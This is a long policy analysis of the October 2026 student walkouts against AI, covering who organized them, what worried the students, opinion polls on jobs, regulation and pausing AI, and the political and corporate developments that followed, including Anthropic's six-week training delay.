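Recruitment is best documented at MIT. On Tuesday, October 13, a week before the walkout, organizers held a 90-minute evening workshop there, part of a series on shaping AI policy through collective action. The sign-up form for *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* was open to undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs, staff, faculty and guests. In their invitation, the organizers acknowledged that many people felt "discouraged or powerless" about AI and offered a national walkout as a way to respond.

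The form also asked people how they had heard of the workshop. The choices included a poster, word of mouth, an email from Radius, the MIT ethics program, and "dormspam," MIT's name for mass emails to its dormitories, but no social media platform. Students at MIT therefore probably heard about the walkout mostly from people and mailing lists they already knew, rather than from national youth groups' posts online.

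The organizers asked recruits whether they would join an "action network" on an ongoing basis and perhaps help lead it by planning strategy or running events. The network may have been connected with the Massachusetts AI Action Network, which sponsored the Boston rally a week later, but that group's name does not appear on the form. Because the campaign hopes to pass a law in 2029, a small group of students who keep coming to meetings would be more useful to it than a much larger group who walk out once.

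### What worried the students

Jobs came up most often. The fear about entry-level work that Ryan Dolinsky expressed at Purchase was typical, and the Florida A&M students also mentioned jobs. In Boston, both Boston 25 News' preview and Adame's included jobs among the topics. Dolinsky, who was worried about coding, studies computer science and was preparing for the kind of work that AI had already taken over at some companies. Students could reasonably worry about entry-level jobs before statistics settled whether those jobs were really disappearing.

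The second complaint was a lack of rules. Aust called AI dangerous and unregulated. The Boston organizers complained that large companies were building more powerful systems too quickly and without enough public oversight. Adame's headline included a related complaint, "It's a black box." A black box is a system whose inner workings people can't see, and the description fits AI models fairly well. Engineers can read every number inside a model but usually can't explain why those numbers produce a particular answer. That makes it harder for regulators to decide whether a model is safe and for students to challenge a decision that an employer or college makes with one.

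Zoe Marks of Purchase made the strongest claim about learning. "People aren't able to read or write anymore," she told News 12, adding that they needed AI to do it for them. Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, and she was describing her classmates rather than citing a study. But as a senior, she would have had about three years of classes and group projects with other students, so she was in a good position to notice how they got their essays done. Seniors in October 2026 would normally have started college in the fall of 2023, most of a year after ChatGPT came out, so it may have been available for Marks's entire time in college.

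Climate was less prominent in accounts of the campus walkouts than on the list of partners. The environment was one of the planned topics in Boston, but the two Purchase students quoted by News 12 don't mention it, and neither does Aust. Surveillance and privacy came up in Tallahassee, but not at Purchase or Fordham.

None of the three students in the News 12 report mentions extinction, though most of the quotations on Irreplaceable's walkout page were about it. Aust, who called AI dangerous, may have been thinking of extinction, or of scams or deepfakes. A local television reporter with a few minutes of airtime is also more likely to pick a remark about essays than one about superintelligence. The three quotations can't show how many protesters feared for humanity's survival.

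The MIT workshop supports the same conclusion, however. Its organizers announced a session on labor, democracy and inequality, with no mention of extinction. A month earlier, every student at the Radius meeting had admitted to being scared about AI safety, so the organizers had an audience for that subject too. They may have covered it in another session of the series, or they may have thought that people already frightened needed less persuading than people worried about finding a job.

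News 12 also described the organizers as calling for an "AI freeze" but the students as calling for restrictions, guardrails and stronger regulations. Someone can want rules for AI without wanting development to stop while Congress writes them. The reporter may have used familiar words for an unfamiliar demand, but Dolinsky, Marks and Aust each describe a problem with AI, and none of them is quoted asking for a halt.

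### Professors

Professors in Boston planned to walk out alongside students, according to Adame's preview, and Boston 25 News reported that organizers expected them at the State House. It is unclear how many came. When a professor walks out, the whole class is free to leave because there is no lecture to attend. Faculty at UMass Boston are public employees, so they were covered by the same state ban on strikes as schoolteachers. Faculty at MIT and Harvard were not, and any professor could have helped with less risk by excusing students who missed class.

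Faculty at one of the listed campuses, the University of Michigan, had already been arguing about AI, though over its use in teaching rather than its development. In November 2025 the Faculty Senate overwhelmingly endorsed a demand for a comprehensive university policy on generative AI. A further motion, the University Senate's *A Call for GenAI-Free Zones*, followed in April 2026.

The motion's main argument is that teachers can't tell whether a student used AI for an essay or a problem set, so they can't accurately judge work done outside the classroom. It also says that AI makes shortcuts so easy that even well-intentioned students take them, and that "a number of our students wish for means to distance themselves" from the technology. It doesn't say how many, and professors who want AI out of their courses have a motive to believe that students agree with them. But Marks's complaint at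 Purchase suggests that such students exist.

Michigan's professors could set up AI-free zones without Congress, for example by having students write by hand in class. A freeze would not solve their problem, but it might keep it from getting worse, since a professor who redesigns a course around what AI can't do has to start again each time a better model comes out.

### Protesting against a tool that most students use

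The News 12 report quotes only supporters of the walkout, so it doesn't show what their classmates thought. A skeptical classmate could have pointed out that students are among AI's heaviest users. An April 2026 survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, found that 57% of American college students used AI for their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily (ThePrint, 2026). If the protesters at Purchase were typical, more than half of them used AI for coursework every week.

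Those figures count students who ask a chatbot to explain a theorem as well as those who hand in an essay it wrote, so they don't show that people can no longer write. They do make it likely that many protesters relied on products from the companies they wanted to restrict.

That isn't necessarily hypocritical. A student who gives up AI alone spends longer on each assignment and may get lower grades than classmates who keep using it. Many might prefer a college where nobody used AI to one where everybody did, but still use it while others do. AI companies make the same argument when they say they can't stop unless their rivals stop too. None of the students in the News 12 report puts it this way, but it is probably the best answer to the charge of hypocrisy. The argument supports a campus-wide rule more directly than it supports a freeze.

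Many more students also disliked AI than were willing to protest against it. On May 8, at a graduation ceremony at the University of Central Florida, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield compared the rise of AI to the industrial revolution. Most of the audience booed, according to ThePrint, and some people shouted "AI sucks." The audience included parents as well as graduates, and booing took little effort because they were already there. To join a walkout, students have to hear about it in time, miss a class and stand in public with a sign. The dozens who walked out at Purchase were probably a small fraction of the students who would have booed.

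Students in the California State University system had made a narrower demand that spring, asking the system not to renew its contract with OpenAI. The system had paid nearly $17 million for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, and was negotiating a new contract. Students for Quality Education led the campaign against renewal, and on April 23 students protested on campuses across the system, according to Chico State's student newspaper, The Orion (*CSU wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State*, 2026). Protesters at Chico State objected to the cost, the environmental damage and where OpenAI puts its money.

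They evidently lost, since Hyson reported that by October the system had a three-year, $39 million contract, which students at San Diego State were asking it to cancel. With roughly 460,000 students, the system pays about $28 per student a year, less than most textbooks cost. This makes the complaint about cost weaker than it seems from the total, although $13 million a year would also pay for many lecturers.

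## Public opinion on job loss and on halting AI

Unease about AI in the fall of 2026 extended far beyond the people who protested on October 20. In a national poll conducted in late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

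The AP published the poll on October 8, twelve days before the walkouts. Only one of the polls described here was still collecting answers on October 20, so they can't show whether the protests changed anyone's mind. A person can also expect AI to destroy jobs without wanting new laws, or want strict laws but no halt, so neither view necessarily means support for a freeze.

### Expecting AI to cost jobs

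In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. YouGov (2026) also found, in February, that most Americans expected fewer jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, put the share expecting fewer jobs at seven in ten and found that Generation Z (people born from about 1997 on) was the most pessimistic.

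People were somewhat less worried about their own families. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on June 9 found that 53% worried AI could put their job or a household member's at risk, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. Part of the difference comes from people such as retired couples, who can expect job losses nationwide but have no jobs to lose. People also tend to judge the national economy more harshly than their own finances.

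By October, many Americans expected AI to make the country richer without creating work. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Their index of feeling about AI stood at 42 out of 100, which is somewhat negative. The index combines answers to six statements, so it does not mean that 42% of people like AI. The expectation of growth without jobs fits Irreplaceable's demand for a stake quite well, because people who expect no job from AI's growth have a reason to want a share in it some other way.

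### Wanting more regulation

Support for regulation was even broader. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 91% of adults considered it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. It also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," while 9% were opposed. Mentioning slower development in the question makes this result more convincing, but hardly anyone opposes safety standards in the abstract, and the question did not specify how strict the standards would be or how long the delay would last.

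The other side could also cite an August survey from Rutgers University. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% is a clear majority but well below 86%, and it is probably the better guide to how people would divide once Congress was debating an actual bill.

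Most Americans also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania put the share at 65% in February and March, and found majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of respondents who said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI" rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

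Groups that favor regulation commission some of these polls. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety measures and runs surveys, reported in June that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) also found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Sponsors can choose questions that favor their position, but university pollsters with no stake in the result found majorities of similar size.

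### Slowing AI down or stopping it

The Quinnipiac poll of September 30 comes closest to measuring support for the protesters' demand. Quinnipiac asked people which of four descriptions of what American AI companies should do was nearest to their own view. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose slowing down, so more than three-quarters wanted companies to at least slow down. Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

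The 30% endorsed only part of what Irreplaceable asked for. They chose a stop that would end once somebody could evaluate safety, with no conditions about public oversight or shared benefits. Some people who chose a slowdown might still have signed the petition if a student had handed it to them. No pollster seems to have asked about the full demand.

Other surveys found more than twice as much support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, reported in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate one until developers prove AI is safe. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and more than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams.

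Much of the difference comes from the answers each poll offered. Someone who wants AI to slow down will probably say yes if asked only whether they support a pause. When Quinnipiac listed a slowdown as a separate answer, many such people chose it. Both results are genuine, but a politician who took the two-thirds to mean that voters insist on a halt would overestimate support for one.

### What happens when a question mentions China

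The published poll questions don't show a collapse in support for halting AI when they mention China or the benefits people would give up, mainly because their wording favors the cautious side in other ways.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters. Eight in ten favored a careful approach to manage AI's potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Support was lower, at just under two-thirds, for the immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's question, which didn't mention China as a reason to continue. This difference doesn't show that mentioning a rival makes people more cautious, because an immediate pause is a stronger measure than a careful approach, which even the head of an AI company would say he favors.

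Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents to the May 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. "Get it right" makes the slow option sound competent and "mistakes" makes the fast one sound reckless, so the question is a weak test of how many breakthroughs people would give up. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had named a specific breakthrough, such as a cancer drug.

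These surveys also reached different people in different months. A pollster could isolate the effect of mentioning China by asking a random half of a sample whether the United States should halt AI development until it is safe, and asking the other half the same question with the words "even if China continues" added. Politicians would learn a lot from the second version, because a national freeze like the one the Boston organizers wanted would not bind China.

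### How precise the polls are, and what has changed since 2023

A poll's margin of error covers only the luck of who ended up in the sample. For a result near 50%, pollsters usually calculate it as

margin = 1.96 × √(*D* × 0.25 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of people interviewed and *D* is the design effect, a penalty for weighting. Pollsters give extra weight to groups they reached too rarely, such as young men, and this makes the result less stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 with a design effect of 1.67. The formula gives 1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.25 / 1,320), or 3.5 percentage points, which agrees with the center's own figure of 3.48. Without the penalty it would be 2.7. The weighted sample is about as precise as a perfectly random one of 790 people.

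A few points either way hardly affect the conclusions about a pause, because results differed by more than 30 points between questions with different answer options. They matter more for trends. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier. The margin of error on the difference between two such surveys is roughly 2.5 points, so the rise could be chance. The big change came earlier, when the figure rose from 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023.

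On that question, then, the public did not turn against AI in 2026, because it had already done so three years earlier. Some narrower measures did move:

- **Anger.** In the Rutgers surveys, the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.
- **Schools.** Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% in the Quinnipiac polls.
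- **Jobs.** Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found more concern about AI costing jobs in 2026, although about three-quarters of Americans had already expected fewer jobs when the series began in 2023.
- **Trust.** Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. That was down from 31% in 2025, but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

The rise in anger probably matters most to protest organizers, because angry people already have someone to blame, while worried people may only read the news more closely.

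| Poll | When | Sample and margin | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz (Axios–CivicScience) | October 1–26, 2026 | Over 7,300 adults | Feeling about AI, 0 to 100 | 42 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | Adults | What AI companies should do | Stop 30%, slow down 47% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Pace of development | Too fast 64%, too slow 8% |
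| Common Dreams (Data for Progress) | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Sanders–Casar bill | More than two-thirds agree |
| Rutgers University | August 2026 | Adults | Strict or minimal regulation | Strict 59%, minimal 25% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults, ±1.8 | Concerned or excited | More concerned 52%, more excited 9% |
| CBS News | May 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults, ±2.7 | Number of jobs | Decrease 65%, increase 18% |

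### Party and age

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about job loss in their household. Still, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, so there were far more potential supporters on the right than Irreplaceable's list of partners would attract.

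The parties differed more on other government priorities. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the AP's report on the poll, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. About eight in ten adults overall thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important to compete with China, the main argument politicians in Washington were using against a slowdown.

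Young adults were more worried than older adults, although they use AI more. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than people over 60. The drop in trust that Gallup found was steepest among 18- to 29-year-olds, from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that young adults' concern kept rising, as did their worry about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that more people are using chatbots, but views of AI's pace remain negative, even among younger adults.

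Using AI regularly evidently doesn't reassure people much. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Utah, told the AP that she regularly used AI to create assignments but was deeply concerned about its effects on children.

### Are young workers already losing out?

Some research supported the fears that students such as Ryan Dolinsky at SUNY Purchase had about their first jobs. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which cover millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do, with programming and customer service near the top, and tracked employment by age from late 2022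 to July 2025.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Among young software developers, employment fell almost 20% from its peak in late 2022.

The 13% decline is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for instance, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 4%. The economists also compared workers within the same company, so company-wide hiring cuts caused by high interest rates would not produce the result. They could not fully rule out other causes that affected the same occupations, such as technology companies hiring less after a hiring spree during the pandemic.

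Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no such disruption in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to measure how much the mix of occupations had shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shift was only about one percentage point larger than at the same stage of the internet's spread in the 1990s, and some of it began before ChatGPT existed. The share of people working in occupations highly exposed to AI stayed about the same. They also found a small divergence between recent college graduates and slightly older ones, which could have come from AI or from a weaker job market.

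The two findings are compatible. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 13% drop in their number would reduce total employment by about a quarter of a percentage point, too little to show up in a measure of the whole labor market. The payroll records are much better for studying such a small group. The household survey is better for checking the claim that AI is already eliminating jobs across the economy, and its results did not support that claim.

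Research from early 2026 suggests that AI's effect on jobs may appear first in hiring. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI. But young people were starting new jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Companies can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, so college seniors looking for work may notice the change well before it shows up in the unemployment rate.

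All three studies ended before the faster progress of summer and fall 2026. They give more support to the students' worry about entry-level work in particular occupations than to the 65% who expected fewer jobs nationwide, though that prediction may still come true.

### How much AI matters to voters

In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But the question was only about AI, so voters didn't have to choose between issues, and the same voter might also call prices, health care and immigration extremely urgent.

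Concern about AI appears lower in Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem, because people have to think of an answer themselves. In 2025, about 1% or fewer named advances in technology. That share may well have risen after the warnings of September 2026, but it would have had to grow many times over to rival the share naming the economy.

Many voters also appear to have been undecided about the politics of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of poll results that names no pollster, covers 1,007 likely voters interviewed online on September 15 and 16, with a margin of error of 4 points. Only 2% were unsure whether they approved of Donald Trump's work as president, but 29% were unsure about his AI policy, including 42% of Republicans. But they had a clear preference on AI itself, with 76% putting safety first and 12% innovation.

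The AP-NORC poll found 31% of adults approving of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproving, leaving almost nobody undecided. The other poll sampled likely voters, who usually have more political opinions than other adults, so the difference in samples can't easily explain the gap in undecided responses. More likely, many people in the AP-NORC poll gave an answer they did not hold strongly.

Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own party would handle AI better.

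This makes the small crowds of October 20 less surprising, since few people will miss a day's pay over an issue they rank well below others. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 30% who would stop powerful AI number about 80 million. If between 1,000 and 3,000 people protested, that was at most one for every 27,000 adults who hold this view.

Some may also have thought that protest was useless. The Future of Life Institute's survey found that Americans wanted strong safeguards even though they saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

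## October 21 to early December: what companies and lawmakers did

No AI company, industry group, member of Congress or White House official seems to have responded publicly to the October 20 protests. A company may have sent a reporter a statement that never ran, or a representative may have praised the students in a newsletter, but no reply made the news. OpenAI had also not answered KQED's questions about a protest outside its offices in 2024, and a reply to two dozen people would mostly have given them publicity. Members of Congress were two weeks from an election.

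By early December, Irreplaceable does not seem to have published an account of what the day achieved, announced another national protest or said how many people had signed its petition. The only measure of success for 2026 in its plan is bringing "millions of people into the fight." The walkouts fell far short of that, though they may have added names to a mailing list, which is useful to a group in its first year.

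Companies and lawmakers did a good deal about AI in the six weeks after the protests, but there is no evidence that the protests caused any of it. Much of it had begun before October 20, and the people responsible gave other reasons for it.

### The November 3 elections

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted superintelligence to become an election issue when he released his bill with Greg Casar in September. He said candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

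Democrats won a new majority in Congress. The simplest explanation is that the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that "a broad voter backlash" against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence on policy partly defined the election, but this is one reporter's summary in an article about the model delay. In the AP-NORC poll, adults trusted the two parties about equally on AI, so the issue alone is unlikely to have moved many of them from one party to the other. AI probably mattered most where residents were fighting a data center and candidates had to take a side.

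It is also unclear what the industry got for the money it gave to its super PAC, Leading the Future. Super PACs had until December 3 to report their spending through the election, so full totals were only just becoming available. Even those totals won't show what the money achieved, because a super PAC can back candidates who would have won anyway and run advertisements about any subject.

Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for the new majority, Johnson reports. The majority party chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote, so hearings on frontier AI seem likely in 2027. A law is much less likely, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto anything that passes until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The regulation Jeffries promised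 could also mean safety tests and reporting rules without a halt.

### The Sanders–Casar bill runs out of time

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to have made no progress after September. Roll Call reported that it had no bill number when its sponsors presented it on September 23. News coverage appears to have stopped soon afterward. Nothing suggests that either chamber held a hearing or a vote, and it is unclear whether other members cosponsored it.

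Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" from the start, because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. Some natural allies were also reluctant to support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach." Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would be a smaller step than a ban, and a president could pursue it without waiting for Congress.

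Bills that have not passed die when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so he would have more influence in a Democratic majority than he had in the minority, but the bill would still face the filibuster and the veto.

Stricter limits on AI chip exports had a better chance in the last weeks of the old Congress, which was considering them as part of an annual defense bill that nearly always passes. The Washington Sun reported on December 3, 2026, that lawmakers were looking for Trump's approval (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the bill to include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

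These measures aim to hold back China and would not slow an American company. The Chip Security Act is still relevant to a freeze because it would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and inspectors enforcing an international limit on training would need much the same thing. The summary of Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill also lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad, so the industry's critics and one of its chief executives wanted similar export policies.

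### Whether states may keep their own AI laws

By the end of November 2026, Congress still had not settled whether federal law should override state AI laws. Republicans had tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing them (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A few weeks later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

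In June 2026 the idea gained a Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the draft would create some federal rules. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

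If Congress passed such a law in early 2027, it would expire in early 2030, just after the deadline Irreplaceable proposes for binding rules. While it was in force, protesters who failed to persuade Congress could not turn to the California or Massachusetts legislatures instead.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. The usual legal argument is that a president's order is not a law passed by Congress, and that an agency can override the states only if Congress has given it that power. If courts accept this, Trump's order can lead to lawsuits against states but can't cancel their laws. The argument would not protect the states from a bill like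 Obernolte and Trahan's.

Amodei sided largely with the states. In his November essay, he argued that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With a floor, every company must meet the federal standard and California may ask for more, while a ceiling would make California drop any requirement that Congress left out. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agreed on both points, but would let federal law override state law on ordinary subjects such as deepfakes and content labels.

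### The White House

President Trump disagreed with the protesters more than any major AI executive did. The October coalition wanted a law against building superintelligence, which he wanted the country to build first. At the United Nations on September 22, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He prefers the term "superintelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call.

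His administration was somewhat more flexible than his speech. During Xi Jinping's state visit that same week, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a footnote. The hotline could help the two governments react to an accident, but it would not limit what either side trains. Amodei also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic uses embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with an employee's access, and he writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry," though companies remained free to refuse them.

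There is no sign that the White House moved toward a freeze after October 20. A freeze before 2029 would require either Trump's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

### Google and the schools that banned AI

Most state legislatures do not meet in the last months of an election year, so few states could pass new laws in these weeks. The liveliest local dispute was over generative AI in schools. New York City and several other districts had banned or suspended students' use of it. On November 3 the *New York Times* reported that Google would block students in schools with such a ban from using its search engine.

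Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Students who tried to search would see a message that their school had made search unavailable. Mayor Zohran Mamdani of New York criticized the company, and by November 19 more than 500 Google employees had signed a petition called "Let Students Search" (Yildirim, 2026, *Google Employees Petition to Let Schools Use Search Without AI*).

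Google ran its search engine for about 25 years without chatbot answers, so it could presumably build a version for schools without them. It may not want to maintain a second product, or may not want schools to get used to one. The dispute exposed a problem with the moratorium that Massachusetts teachers wanted. A school committee can vote to keep AI out of class, but if a company has built AI into a tool that students already depend on, banning AI may mean losing the tool too. New York can bargain over this because it has the country's largest school district, but a town with two schools probably can't.

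### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The center is best known for its one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, which Amodei signed. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the center accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

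Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. *AISN #86* (November 2026), the center's newsletter, reported that the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They and the safety researchers could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, which makes the list good evidence of distrust in the company. It is weak evidence of support for a halt because the two groups would want opposite remedies.

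The statement came out during Anthropic's initial public offering, when criticism could reach investors as well as engineers. It is unclear whether the company answered directly. A passage in Amodei's November 30 essay seems to respond to the statement, although he may have had older critics in mind. Anthropic's strategy, which it calls a "Race to the Top," is to adopt a responsible practice and let competition spread it. Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it.

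He concedes that the strategy works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence so that it can set an example for other companies. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and because a company can set an example from second place.

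### Anthropic's delays

Amodei announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The company had taken several separate steps, each holding back something different, but Johnson's report treats the training delay and a pause on releases as one decision.

| Step | What waits | For how long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Other research |
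| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters against misuse improve | Use of models already released |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by employees | During further testing and work on monitoring | Limited internal use |
| Waiting period, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Research with older models |

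The training delay is the closest of these to a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints Amodei's paragraph explaining it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. It wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. He says Anthropic did not delay because of an incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. If Anthropic is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

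He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up almost half of it. Outsiders can't easily check the delay because nobody outside the company knew when the training was supposed to start. The embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture might be able to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. That could matter more than the six weeks if the move lasts.

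In February the company had argued that it made no sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors went ahead. Now it had briefly stopped one important activity alone, without promising to do so again. But Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief.

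He also outlined a federal law with five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to accept them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
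5. **Pacing.** The law slows the frontier itself, either by limiting the compute used for AI research or by blocking new models until safeguards catch up.

Amodei prefers the second form of pacing because it would give companies that want to resume training a reason to build better safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal center for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. The government could then stop a private company from training a model, as it could under the Sanders–Casar bill. But the bill would halt training first and make companies earn permission to resume, while Amodei would let them continue until the government found an unacceptable risk.

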